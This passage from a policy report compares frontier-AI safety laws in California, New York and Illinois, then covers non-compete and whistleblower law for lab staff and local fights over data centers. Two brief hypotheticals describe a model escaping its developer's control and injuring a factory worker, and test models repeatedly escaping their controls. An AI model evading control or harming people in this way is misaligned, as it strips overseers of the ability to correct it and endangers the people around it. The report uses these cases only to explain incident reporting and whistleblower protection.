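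New York copied from California's law but set a shorter deadline, and its new office can write rules, including rules that require developers to report or publish more. California's emergency office has no comparable general power.

### Where Illinois goes further

Of the three states, only Illinois requires audits. From 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it has met the law's requirements on frameworks and disclosure, including the requirement to follow its own framework. The auditor doesn't have to judge whether the framework is adequate or whether a model is safe.

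The auditor must have access to unredacted documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking. The auditor's report must describe any material deviations from the law's requirements and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

The law partly addresses Charlie Bullock's worry that auditors would compete by being lenient. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the audit's result. But the developer still chooses its auditor and can switch to another the next year.

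The audits could also help California. Most developers will probably use one framework for the whole country, so an auditor hired under Illinois law will check the same promises that SB 53 enforces. If the auditor reports that a company broke its framework, California's attorney general can read that finding and use it as a lead. A developer could avoid this by writing a separate framework for Illinois, but it would then have to explain why its promises differ between states.

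The audit is Illinois's main addition to what California requires. Davis Wright Tremaine also lists Illinois's internal reporting channel for employees, with its monthly updates, as going further than California's law, but SB 53 already requires nearly the same thing.

### One incident, three reports

Suppose that in March 2027 a large developer in San Francisco loses control of a model that it already sells nationwide, and the model interferes with factory equipment and injures a worker. All three laws treat a loss of control that injures someone as a critical safety incident. If the developer discovers what happened at 9 a.m. on Monday, March 1, it has these deadlines:

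- **Tuesday, March 2, at 9 a.m.** If the developer already knows that the model still poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell a suitable authority, such as the police. One call might satisfy all three laws.
- **Thursday, March 4, at 9 a.m.** It must report to New York's new office, and to both the emergency management agency and the attorney general in Illinois.
- **Tuesday, March 16.** It must report to California's Office of Emergency Services.

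The developer could write one report for all four states. Each state asks for the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a short, plain description, and each state's reporting form must also cover whether the incident involved internal use of the model. But the developer would have to file the report separately with each state, because none of the laws treats a report to another state as a report to its own officials. New York's office may pass reports on to other governments, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes, but that wouldn't fulfill the developer's duty to report to them. The simplest approach is to send the same document to all four offices by Thursday morning and correct it later, since every state allows corrections.

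In a less clear-cut case, the deadlines would start at different times. New York and Illinois start counting when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. California starts counting at discovery, which a developer might argue comes only after its investigation.

An incident during development could also fall outside New York's law. If an unreleased model ran only in California and Texas, it might not count as developed, deployed or operating in New York. The reporting rules in California and Illinois have no such limit.

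### When a federal rule could stand in for the state ones

Each law has an *interoperability clause*, which lets a developer meet a state duty by following a federal standard instead. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) describes the procedure, which has the same basic steps everywhere:

1. A state agency designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document that meets the conditions in the state's law.
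2. A developer declares that it will follow the federal standard.
3. The state treats the developer as complying for as long as it meets that standard.
4. If the developer fails to meet the federal standard, it has violated the state's law.

Because of the last step, a state could enforce federal guidance that no federal agency can. The federal standard doesn't have to require reports to the state, but New York still asks for a copy of each report.

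In California and New York, the clause covers only incident reports, so a developer would still have to publish its framework and transparency reports under state law even if a federal rule qualified. Illinois's clause can cover the whole act, but only if the federal standard matches Illinois on incident reporting, reducing catastrophic risk and independent audits. A federal law without audits would not replace any part of the Illinois act, even if its incident reporting rules were excellent.

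The federal reporting rules must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than," the state's. None of the laws defines substantial equivalence, so the state agency has to judge it. If Congress required reports within seven days, California could easily accept that, because its own deadline is 15 days. New York and Illinois, which set a deadline of three days, could reasonably decide that seven is not substantially equivalent. A developer would then use the federal rule in California and the state rules in the other two.

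The clauses don't appear to have applied to anything yet. CSIS notes that the White House's June 2026 order created only a voluntary system for giving the government early access to models, which is different from incident reporting.

### A shared template

CSIS finds broad agreement on how to govern frontier models. In nearly every jurisdiction it reviewed, developers must have a safety framework, publish it, assess their models' risks and reduce them. It also finds that state bills lose their most contested provisions as they advance and come to resemble one another. The remaining disagreements concern which models and harms to cover, and the widest gap is between the American states and the European Union. Europe's strictest duties start at 10^25 operations of training compute, a tenth of the states' threshold, and extend to harms such as large-scale manipulation.

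CSIS understates how much the states' reporting deadlines differ. It lists Illinois's deadline as 15 days, but the enacted law sets it at 72 hours, so California now has the longest deadline.

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a center-right think tank, also finds that the three laws share a core of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* goes further, describing them as an apparently coordinated set that forms "a coherent compliance regime" and moves American rules toward something comparable to Europe's AI Act. The laws do resemble the AI Act in form, but CSIS's comparison shows that they are much narrower.

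State laws that agree with each other may still be inadequate. CSIS calls the most widely accepted measures a "minimum common denominator" and doubts they would be enough to prevent a catastrophe. New York's shorter list of incidents is an example of what states can lose when they make their laws agree.

New state laws could still depart from the template. Massachusetts is considering a bill much like California's, but Michigan's bill would cover developers that spend more than $5 million on computing for a model and more than $100 million across all models in a year. It would also require audits. If it passed unchanged, some companies could have duties in Michigan and nowhere else.

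### How many laws there are

People who warn of a patchwork usually cite a number much larger than three. *AI Regulation Is Coming to Your State*, from the free-market think tank FREOPP, counts 1,561 AI-related bills that lawmakers in 45 states had introduced by March 2026, already more than in all of 2024. But most bills never become law, and a bill imposes no duties until it does.

Counts of AI bills also depend on what people include. The Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, counted 210 bills in 42 states in 2025 that could directly or indirectly affect how private companies develop or use AI, according to DC Journal's *AI Regulatory Governance in 2026*.

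States have enacted hundreds of AI laws. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) reports that most of them either do little of substance, such as setting up a study committee or school curriculum guidelines, or place no mandates on AI developers or deployers. By FREOPP's count, California alone passed 24 AI laws in 2024 and 2025, including SB 53 and laws on training data and companion chatbots.

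Only California, New York and Illinois have passed broad safety laws for frontier developers, and only California's was in force in early December 2026. (CSIS mentions that Virginia and Connecticut have also passed laws on organizations that independently verify AI systems.)

Other state AI laws also affect some frontier developers. OpenAI sells a chatbot, so it has to follow state chatbot laws, which may differ more from state to state than frontier laws do. Laws on deepfakes can affect developers too, while laws on hiring software fall largely on employers. But someone who wants Congress to override SB 53 needs to show that frontier laws themselves are a burden, which a count of chatbot and hiring bills doesn't do.

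### What the cost estimates measure

The largest figure in this debate comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group whose members include Google and Meta. It estimated that a ten-year pause on state AI laws would save the federal government $600 billion between 2026 and 2035, as S&P Global (2025) reported. That averages $60 billion a year and is not an estimate of what companies would spend on compliance.

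CCIA bases its estimate on two expected effects. It expects federal agencies to pay less for goods and services if suppliers don't have to deal with state rules. It also expects an AI productivity boom, which would raise incomes and therefore tax revenue. The result depends on how many laws states would otherwise pass over ten years, how much those laws would slow the use of AI, and how much AI would raise productivity. Small changes in these assumptions could change the total by hundreds of billions of dollars.

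None of this is strong evidence about frontier laws. CCIA published the estimate in 2025, before New York finalized the text of its law and before Illinois acted. The estimate also covers state AI rules of every kind, and requiring a handful of companies to publish safety plans seems unlikely to account for much of the total.

None of the three laws dictates what a developer puts into its model, so none requires even a second training run. Kevin Frazier's objection on the legal blog Notice & Comment, that laboratories can't afford a separate training run for each state, therefore doesn't apply to them, though it is more directly about frontier developers.

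The cost of complying is mostly staff time, auditors and fees. If each state's law cost a developer $2 million a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, three states would cost $6 million, or 1.2% of the $500 million in revenue at which a developer counts as large. Fifty states would cost $100 million, or 20%. OpenAI or Google could manage even the higher figure, but it would hurt a company just over the threshold. The cost argument is therefore much stronger as a warning about many more states passing laws with their own forms and fees than as a complaint about the three laws that exist.

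### What would count as a conflict

Two laws conflict when a developer can't obey both. If one state required a developer to publish the full results of its biological-weapons tests and another made publishing them a crime, the developer couldn't comply with both laws, whatever its budget or staff. But if one state requires a report within three days and another within 15, the developer can satisfy both by reporting within three.

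By this test, the three frontier laws do not conflict. A developer can satisfy all of them by following the strictest version of each duty, which means reporting within 72 hours, describing its framework in detail, publishing machine-readable summaries, hiring an auditor, and filing ownership statements in two states. Each law also lets developers redact published documents to protect public safety or to comply with federal or state law, which leaves some room to avoid conflicts with other rules.

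The laws could come closest to conflicting if officials read the same framework differently, as OpenAI and its critics did over GPT-5.3-Codex. From 2028, California's attorney general could accept a developer's reading of an ambiguous promise while an Illinois auditor rejected it. The developer could still comply by following the stricter reading or by writing its framework more clearly. If it got this wrong, all three states could seek penalties for the same mistake, up to $3 million in total for a first violation and $7 million for a repeat.

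Laws about what models do are more likely to create a real conflict. If one state required developers to train models to refuse certain requests and another prohibited those refusals, a developer might be able to comply by filtering answers by the user's location. If both rules applied to the underlying model, the developer would need two models, and Frazier's objection would be a good one.

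## Does employment law act as a check on developers?

The frontier laws put duties on companies, while employment law affects whether staff who disagree with their company can join a rival, start their own firm, or warn officials without losing their jobs. California gives staff more freedom to leave than almost any other place with a large AI industry, and SB 53 gave some of them new protection for reporting dangers. Both can put pressure on a developer, but staff decide when to use them and for what purpose.

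### California's ban on non-competes

A *non-compete clause* bars an employee from joining or founding a rival for a period after leaving. California has refused to enforce these clauses since 1872. Section 16600 of its Business and Professions Code (California Legislature, *2024 California Code*, 2024) voids "every contract by which anyone is restrained from engaging in a lawful profession," with a few exceptions. In *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008), the state's Supreme Court refused to add an exception for narrow restraints. Even a clause that barred a researcher from joining one named rival for a month would therefore probably be void.

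A void noncompete clause can still keep people in their jobs if they don't know it's void. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 699* (2023) found that California employers were still having staff sign such clauses. Since January 2024, the bill has made it a civil violation to put one in an employment contract or try to enforce it, and employees can sue for damages and legal fees. A companion law required employers to write to affected current and recent staff by February 14, 2024. According to Vaquill, a legal software vendor, breaking that rule is an act of unfair competition, so the attorney general and some city attorneys can sue over it.

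Under SB 699, void clauses are also unenforceable "regardless of where and when the contract was signed." Its reach is unclear. A year after the law took effect, the employment law firm Fisher Phillips found several competing interpretations and no ruling from a California appeals court. The case for applying the law is strongest when someone moves to California for a job and a former employer elsewhere objects. A Texas court doesn't have to apply it, though, so the result may depend on which court acts first.

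Another Californian law, section 925 of the Labor Code, limits when employers can send disputes with Californian staff to courts in other states. It does not cover employees whose own lawyer helped negotiate the contract, an exception that Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024) calls the "principal loophole." This exception may matter more for AI researchers than for most workers, because people negotiating multimillion-dollar pay packages often hire lawyers.

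California also limits employers' ability to make quitting expensive. Under AB 692, which applies to contracts signed since January 1, 2026, an employer generally can't require workers to repay money because they quit. An employer can still reclaim part of a signing bonus, but the repayment period can't exceed two years, the amount owed must shrink over time, and the worker must have the option of receiving the bonus at the end of that period instead. Someone who took a $2 million bonus with a two-year term and quit after 18 months would owe at most a quarter of it, or $500,000. The law doesn't stop a company from canceling an employee's unearned shares, which is often a much larger cost of leaving.

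### One researcher in two cities

Suppose a safety researcher at a San Francisco developer concludes that her employer tests its models too little. A rival has offered her a job, and she is also thinking about starting a company.

1. She resigns. Unless her contract requires notice, she can stop work that day.
2. She gives up her unvested shares and may have to repay part of a recent signing bonus.
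3. She returns her laptop and documents. She still has a duty to keep the company's secrets.
4. She can start at the rival, or found a competitor, the next morning.

If she worked for Google DeepMind in London, she might have to wait much longer. Fortune (2025) relayed reports that DeepMind was enforcing non-competes of six to 12 months on some researchers. English courts uphold such a clause if it protects a legitimate interest, such as confidential information, and goes no further than reasonably necessary.

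1. She gives notice, which for senior staff can last months. DeepMind can put her on *garden leave*, meaning that it keeps paying her but gives her no work.
2. Her non-compete then applies, often with the garden leave subtracted from it.
3. If she joins a rival early, DeepMind can ask the High Court for an order to stop her. Founding a competing company would carry the same risk.
4. She starts her new job up to a year after she stopped work, by which time much of what she knew about DeepMind's models is out of date.

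The delay protects DeepMind's secrets, but it weakens her threat to leave, since no rival can benefit quickly from her departure. If she moved to San Francisco instead, she could ask a California court to declare the clause void under SB 699, but an English judge wouldn't have to agree and could still issue an order against her.

Non-competes haven't stopped people from leaving DeepMind. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, cites data from the firm Zeki showing that 25% of the researchers and engineers who left in the previous year went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. In spring 2023, DeepMind was hiring about 12 such people for each one who left, but by summer 2026 it was hiring only about two. These figures cover its offices worldwide, so they don't show how long the London staff had to wait before starting new jobs.

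The British government now wants to change the law on non-competes. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said in October 2026 that some companies had gone "too far" with them, according to *Non-compete clauses which ‘trap’ workers to be prevented under new law* (James, 2026). The month before, 20 founders signed an open letter against non-competes, long notice periods and garden leave. Former DeepMind staff at the startup Inherent Labs published the letter, according to *Велика Британія планує скасувати правила неконкуренції, що розлютили ШІ стартапи* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report.

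Whether AI researchers benefit will depend on the details, and Burnham gave none, as Crane (2026) pointed out in *Legislation on Non-Compete Clauses*. The government's earlier options ranged from a Californian-style ban to a ban only for people earning less than, for example, £125,140 a year (Global Workplace Insider, 2025). The CMA, Britain's competition authority, prefers a salary threshold, with a time limit on clauses above it. Most frontier researchers would probably earn more than the threshold. *Banning non-competes is a hollow victory* (Ward-Brennan, 2026) argues that even a complete ban might do less than its supporters hope, because firms can use longer garden leave instead.

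### What studies of mobility found

The best-known case for California's rule comes from a 1999 article by the law professor Ronald Gilson. He compared Silicon Valley with Route 128, the technology district around Boston. The two had similar numbers of technology jobs in 1975, but Silicon Valley added about three times as many over the next 15 years. The sociologist AnnaLee Saxenian had attributed this to a more open business culture, which Gilson thought was a result of the law. Massachusetts enforced non-competes and California didn't, so Californian engineers could change employers freely and take their know-how with them. He argued that this helped the region as a whole learn faster, even though each firm lost some secrets.

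Gilson proposed a plausible mechanism but compared only two regions, which differed in many other ways. For example, Boston's biggest computer companies had committed to minicomputers just before personal computers replaced them.

Bruce Fallick, Charles Fleischman and James Rebitzer tested part of Gilson's argument in 2006. They used monthly interviews from a large federal household survey to see how often people changed employers between 1994 and 2001. Among male college graduates in the computer industry, those in Silicon Valley were about 0.8 percentage points more likely to change employers in a given month, which made their rate roughly 40% higher than average. Computer workers elsewhere in California also changed employers more often, which fits Gilson's explanation. But Californians in other industries didn't, even though section 16600 covers them too, so the law may allow job-hopping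 without being enough to cause it.

In 1985, Michigan repealed its ban on non-competes, apparently by accident, while rewriting its antitrust law. In a 2009 study, Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming used patent records to compare how often inventors changed employers in Michigan and in states that still refused to enforce the clauses. Michigan inventors' mobility fell by 8.1% relative to the others, and by about twice as much among those with highly specialized skills, as frontier AI researchers have. The records miss anyone who changed jobs without filing patents at both employers. Many Michigan inventors also worked in or around a troubled car industry, though the researchers tried to adjust for that.

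Together, these studies make it fairly likely that enforcing non-competes reduces how often technical staff change jobs. None of them measured whether companies become more careful when staff can leave more easily.

### Trade-secret suits

California employers can still sue former employees who take trade secrets, meaning information that is valuable because the company keeps it secret. These suits partly replace non-competes, but the employer must show that someone took, disclosed or used a secret, or is threatening to.

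In some states, a court can bar an employee from taking a new job if they would inevitably use their old employer's secrets there. A federal appeals court applying Illinois law blocked a PepsiCo manager's move on this basis in 1995. A California appeals court rejected the idea in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002), reasoning that it would create a non-compete after the fact.

xAI has tested how far these suits can go. In August 2025 it sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI, and accused him of copying confidential files. A federal judge in California, Rita Lin, temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI. For Li, the immediate effect was much like that of a non-compete, although the order rested on evidence about files and not on his choice of employer.

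A month later xAI sued OpenAI itself, alleging that it had hired xAI staff to obtain secrets. Judge Lin dismissed xAI's first complaint in February 2026 because it didn't adequately allege that OpenAI encouraged the theft or used what the employees took, but she let xAI revise it. The difference between the two rulings suggests that a researcher who leaves with only her experience is fairly safe in California, and so is the company that hires her. She may still have to pay for lawyers, and the prospect of a suit could deter her from founding a company.

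### Bans in other states

Minnesota banned new non-competes in 2023. Washington State later passed a ban that takes effect in June 2027. It will matter more for AI than Minnesota's because Microsoft has its headquarters in Washington. Until then, Washington allows non-competes for workers who earn more than a set threshold, which frontier researchers easily exceed. New York's legislature passed a ban in 2023, but Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it. The Federal Trade Commission tried to ban most non-competes nationwide in 2024, but a court in Texas struck the rule down, and the commission dropped its appeal in 2025.

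Florida, by contrast, has since July 2025 let employers hold some highly paid staff to non-competes of up to four years. A developer could therefore gain by moving its researchers from San Francisco to Miami, but the researchers would have good reason to refuse. Moving only the official headquarters wouldn't help the developer much, because California's rules protect people who work in the state. SpaceX's AI staff in Palo Alto, for example, can still leave for a competitor.

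### What a whistleblower can report

SB 53 added protections to California's Labor Code for employees who would rather report a danger than resign over it. The state's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the same code, still applies. *How California's New AI Law Protects Whistleblowers* (Booth, 2025) links SB 53's protections to concerns that staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind had raised.

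| | SB 53 | General California law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who has protection | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | All employees |
| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53's rules for developers | A violation of any law or regulation |
| Whom they may tell | The attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with power to investigate or correct the problem | Any government or law enforcement agency, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate or correct the problem |
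| Anonymous internal channel | Required at large developers | Not required |

SB 53's main addition is that a covered employee can report a danger even if nobody has broken a law. This matters because few laws restrict what a frontier developer may train. An employee who sees test models repeatedly escaping their controls could go to the attorney general before anyone is hurt, provided she reasonably believes the risk is catastrophic. The developer might have no duty to report the same events.

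California's statute requires a large developer to update an employee who reports anonymously every month on its investigation. The developer must also share reports with its officers and directors every quarter, withholding a report from anyone accused in it. If an employee shows that her disclosure contributed to her dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Californian employers already had that burden under general law. From 2027, the attorney general must publish an anonymized summary of employees' reports each year.

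Luskin (2025) thinks the protections fall short overall, but credits the law for secure reporting channels and for making companies tell employees about their rights. Greenberg Traurig (2025) says these notices must go to all employees, but the statute requires them only for covered employees.

The definition of a covered employee is SB 53's biggest weakness. It clearly includes someone who runs dangerous-capability tests, but probably not an engineer who notices a security flaw while working on a chatbot's memory. The general whistleblower law would protect that engineer if she reported a violation of SB 53, but she would have much less protection if she reported a practice that was dangerous but lawful. SB 53 also leaves out contractors, because they aren't employees.

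The list of recipients also excludes private safety evaluators, journalists and the public. SB 53 therefore probably didn't protect the three safety employees whom OpenAI fired over alleged disclosures to outside evaluators. British whistleblower law is broader. It covers workers in any role who report a danger to someone's health or safety, and under strict conditions it can protect a disclosure to the press.

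### Promises not to criticize

In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing staff to accept a *non-disparagement clause*, which barred them from ever criticizing the company, and to keep the clause secret. People who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, expected to give up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the threat to staff's shares. The company then dropped the terms and released most former staff from them.

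California's ban on non-competes didn't prevent these terms, because they left people free to work wherever they liked. SB 53 wouldn't fully prevent them today either. It bars a developer from using a contract to stop a covered employee from talking to the attorney general, but it doesn't clearly bar the developer from paying her not to talk to a newspaper.

The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* describes a similar restriction on DeepMind's British staff, whose contracts bar them from criticizing Google even after they leave. Staff petitioned against the clause, and in November 2026 Google said it was removing the clause from new contracts. Existing contracts remain unchanged, though Google says it doesn't plan to enforce the clause against people who have left. British law already voids any term that prevents a protected disclosure. One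 employee told the Washington Post that if the clause isn't enforceable, its purpose is "to basically intimidate people."

### Does free movement make developers safer?

Employment law may act as a check on developers by limiting non-competes, which makes it easier for staff to leave over safety. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they disagreed with it about safety, and a long non-compete could have delayed them or driven them out of the field. In 2024 Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling future systems, moved to Anthropic after accusing OpenAI of putting "shiny products" ahead of safety. A developer that depends on a few hundred specialists has a reason to listen to them if many care about safety and could leave at short notice.

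But the same people know how to build powerful models. Anthropic became one of OpenAI's strongest competitors, and competition is one of the main reasons developers hurry. Gilson thought free movement helped Silicon Valley because know-how leaked between firms, but that leakage is a drawback if slower progress is safer.

Most people do not seem to change employers because of safety. The DeepMind staff whom Nolan interviewed spoke of cash offers, low morale, frustration over Google's place in the AI race, and the appeal of shares in companies about to go public. Noam Shazeer left DeepMind for OpenAI in June 2026, after Google had paid more than $2 billion to hire him and part of his startup's team, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026).

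Staff can also use their freedom to leave against oversight. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board, the company's main internal check, fired Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless he returned. The threat was believable because California law left them free to join a competitor, and it forced the board to bring Altman back within days.

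On balance, researchers' freedom to change employers probably makes a developer more responsive to what they want. That helps safety only when enough of them want the company to be more careful. California can't direct this pressure, since section 16600 protects researchers whether they think their employer is reckless or too slow.

### Staff pressure since 2025

The clearest recent test was over military work. In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage for the Pentagon, and several resigned. Google abandoned the project, as IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* recounts. In April 2026, staff asked Google in a letter to refuse classified military work. According to Quartz (2026), they also asked it to disclose its existing Pentagon contracts and create an ethics board with employee members. More than 18 senior staff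 signed the letter, but Google made a classified deal with the Pentagon.

DeepMind employees in London then sought union recognition, partly over military contracts, as Nolan (2026) reported in May. Two researchers resigned over the issue in October, which led British colleagues to check their own contracts and find the non-disparagement clause, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). Google changed its new contracts after they protested, but it hasn't said that the protest caused the change.

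Former employees were among those who campaigned against OpenAI's plan to end its nonprofit's control, a plan the company dropped in 2025. They could supply arguments and inside knowledge, but their case was probably stronger because two attorneys general had the legal power to act on it.

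## Do local decisions on data centers restrain developers or move the building?

Frontier developers need data centers to train their models, and building one usually requires approval from several local and state bodies. A refusal can therefore cost a developer far more than a $1 million fine under SB 53. But it restrains the developer only if the project can't get approved through a lawsuit, in another county, or on land already zoned for it.

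### Who can say no

Each state divides these decisions differently, but most large projects in the United States need some version of the following.

| Approval | Who usually decides | Room to refuse or set conditions | How people contest the decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rezoning | City council, county board or township board | Wide | Lawsuit by the applicant; in some places, a referendum |
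| Conditional-use permit and site plan | Planning commission or zoning board | Limited to standards in the zoning code, such as noise and traffic | Appeal to a local board or a court |
| Environmental review | The body granting the main permit, in states that require a review | Rarely stops a project alone, but can lead to changes | Lawsuit over whether the review was adequate |
| Air permit for on-site turbines | State agency or local health department | Limited by the Clean Air Act; can require pollution controls | Hearing before a permit board, then court |
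| Water and sewer permits | City utility or state agency | Depends on supply, discharges and runoff | Agency appeal, then court |
| Tax abatement | City, county or state development agency | Wide; often tied to jobs or investment | Vote by the same body; occasionally a referendum |

A local government has the most freedom when a project needs a rezoning, because changing the zoning map is a kind of lawmaking. A board can refuse a rezoning because it wants the land to stay farmland. The board has much less freedom over a conditional-use permit. If the code lists standards and the applicant meets them, a court will probably overturn a refusal.

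If the zoning already allows the building, the company may need only routine construction permits. Planners call this building *by right*, and it is how xAI opened its data center in Memphis. City council member Rhonda Logan explained in West Kentucky Star's *Memphis rejects data center moratorium in favor of 135-day review* that Elon Musk could buy the land and open the data center because the city had already zoned it industrial. "The only thing that we can do is land use," she said. A draft ordinance in Savannah, Georgia, would close that route by pausing large data centers and stopping companies from converting warehouses and industrial buildings of 200,000 square feet or more.

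Residents can sometimes overrule a council that approves a data center, but many attempts fail on procedural grounds. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* describes several attempts from spring 2026. Opponents of a rezoning in Frederick County, Maryland, needed 15,611 valid signatures and collected 21,029. In Joplin, Missouri, opponents collected about 2,800 of the 5,000 they needed. The clerk in Marana, Arizona, rejected petitions that left out the legal descriptions of the properties. A Missouri judge ruled that the city of Independence didn't have to hold a vote on its tax incentives for a data center.

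### The votes of November 3, 2026

*Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers that day and favored limits in 40 of them. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain large developments.

| Type of measure | Number | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
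| Full ban on data centers | 5 | Approved |
| Partial ban, in some cases on large data centers only | 12 | Approved |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Approved |
| Zoning rules for areas outside cities | 2 | Approved |
| Voter approval for big projects | 2 | Approved |
| Financial guarantees from companies seeking tax breaks | 1 | Approved |
| Non-binding statement of opposition | 2 | Approved |
| Non-binding statement of support | 7 | Defeated |
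| Rezoning of land for data centers | 4 | Defeated |
| Permission to build in a particular area | 1 | Defeated |
| Terms for negotiating with a data-center company | 1 | Defeated |
| Review requirement (Harwood) | 1 | Defeated |

Of the 40 results, nine only advise officials and 31 have some legal effect. Twenty of those 31 ban or pause at least some construction. Residents, rather than councils, proposed most of the measures. *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026), a lobbying firm's tracker, listed 38 measures in September, 31 of which had qualified by petition. Many of the bans exempt small data centers by applying only above 25 megawatts. An attempt to put the same threshold into Ohio's constitution failed when its backers missed the July deadline for submitting 413,487 signatures.

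People voted mainly over their surroundings and their bills. *Voters across the country reject data centers* (Whalen, 2026) lists energy costs, pollution, water, noise and the loss of farmland among activists' concerns. In *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026), a Florida organizer says that utility bills and data centers came up almost every time he knocked on a door. In an NBC exit poll that Whalen cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The poll asked about AI and data centers together, so it can't show how many voters were worried about AI models themselves.

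Few of these votes affected a site that a frontier developer is known to use. Apart from Port Washington, Wisconsin, no town on Montminy's map has one of the large sites that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Microsoft had announced by the start of 2026, although several are suburbs of Columbus, Ohio, where Google and Meta have data centers. Bonatesta names only one data-center company, EdgeConneX, which builds for other firms. In Port Washington, the developer Vantage is building a campus for OpenAI and Oracle. Voters there decided in April, by 66% to 34%, to require a public vote on special tax districts worth $10 million or more. Krawczyk's *Data centers are on the ballot in 2026* describes this as a response to unwanted construction. The requirement is an obstacle for later projects, but the city had already approved Vantage's campus.

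The moratoria that followed the election have been similarly limited so far. On November 10, Boise, Idaho, immediately paused "mega data centers", though it had no applications for any. The day before, Edmond, Oklahoma, had extended an existing pause until the end of June 2027. *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) also lists Memphis and Marshalltown, Iowa, but both had paused applications before the election. Cities use moratoria to give themselves time to write rules. In Arkansas, the City of Little Rock's draft *An Ordinance to Establish a Temporary Eighteen-(18) Month Moratorium* would have the city study water, wastewater, noise and emergency services first.

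Moratoria can also lead to lawsuits. Nashville paused data centers while a subsidiary of DC BLOX was trying to build one near the city's zoo. The council also agreed to take the land by eminent domain, the government's power to buy property from an unwilling owner. A federal judge dismissed the company's lawsuit, West Kentucky Star reports, but the company planned to file an amended one.

### xAI in Memphis and Southaven

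xAI opened its first Memphis data center, Colossus, in June 2024, in a former Electrolux factory near Boxtown, a neighborhood that freedmen founded in 1863. Because the land was already industrial, the city had no rezoning to refuse. It also had no rules on how far data centers must be from schools or how much noise they may make, as council member JB Smiley Jr. told the Memphis Flyer.

The local utility couldn't supply enough power at first, so xAI brought in gas turbines. The turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which form smog, so they came under the authority of the Shelby County Health Department, which issues air permits in Memphis under the federal Clean Air Act. xAI installed 35 turbines without a permit, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025). The company's supporters pointed to a rule that allowed temporary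 turbines for up to 364 days, while the law center, which represents opponents, says the installation was unlawful.

On July 2, 2025, the department approved 15 permanent turbines, with equipment that removes much of the nitrogen oxide from the exhaust. The NAACP and a local group, Young, Gifted & Green, appealed to the county's Air Pollution Control Board. The Tri-State Defender reported that the board rejected the appeal 6 to 1 on December 15 after a seven-hour hearing. xAI told the television station WREG that it had by then shut down all the temporary turbines at the site. The county process left xAI with fewer and cleaner turbines but did not stop the data center.

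xAI put the power plant for its second Memphis data center, Colossus 2, a short distance away in Southaven, Mississippi. That same July, Mississippi's environmental regulator told the company that its turbines needed no air permit because they were "mobile," since they sat on trailers, and would each stay less than a year. Installation began on August 1, according to the NAACP's complaint as reported in Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI ‘Colossus’ Data Center*. By the following April, the plant had at least 27 turbines, which could generate 495 megawatts.

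Weaker rules may partly explain the company's choice of Southaven, but Shelby County had also tolerated temporary turbines, and the Southaven property had the separate appeal of being a former power plant. The case shows that a developer can put its chips in one state and its generators in another. Memphis got the data center, while Mississippi regulated the generators' exhaust, which can drift across the state line.

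Mississippi approved a permanent 1.2-gigawatt plant of 41 turbines in March 2026. About 20 turbines were already running, according to E&E News' *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines*. The NAACP appealed, partly because the Memphis area already fails federal smog standards. It argued that the state's own rules require new polluters in such areas to obtain *offsets*, which are cuts in emissions from other sources nearby. The state's permit board heard the appeal over two days in November and upheld its earlier decision, according to *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven* (Ireland, 2026).

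Opponents have done better in federal court. The NAACP sued in April under the Clean Air Act, which lets private citizens enforce it. The Justice Department tried to end the case, but the court refused on October 19. On October 30, Judge Debra Brown rejected xAI's motion to dismiss. Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, explains that xAI had relied on the state's exemption, but the judge held that the state's opinion didn't bind the court and that the plant was not a mobile source under the federal rules. A developer that moves to a lenient state can therefore still be held to the federal minimum if somebody sues.

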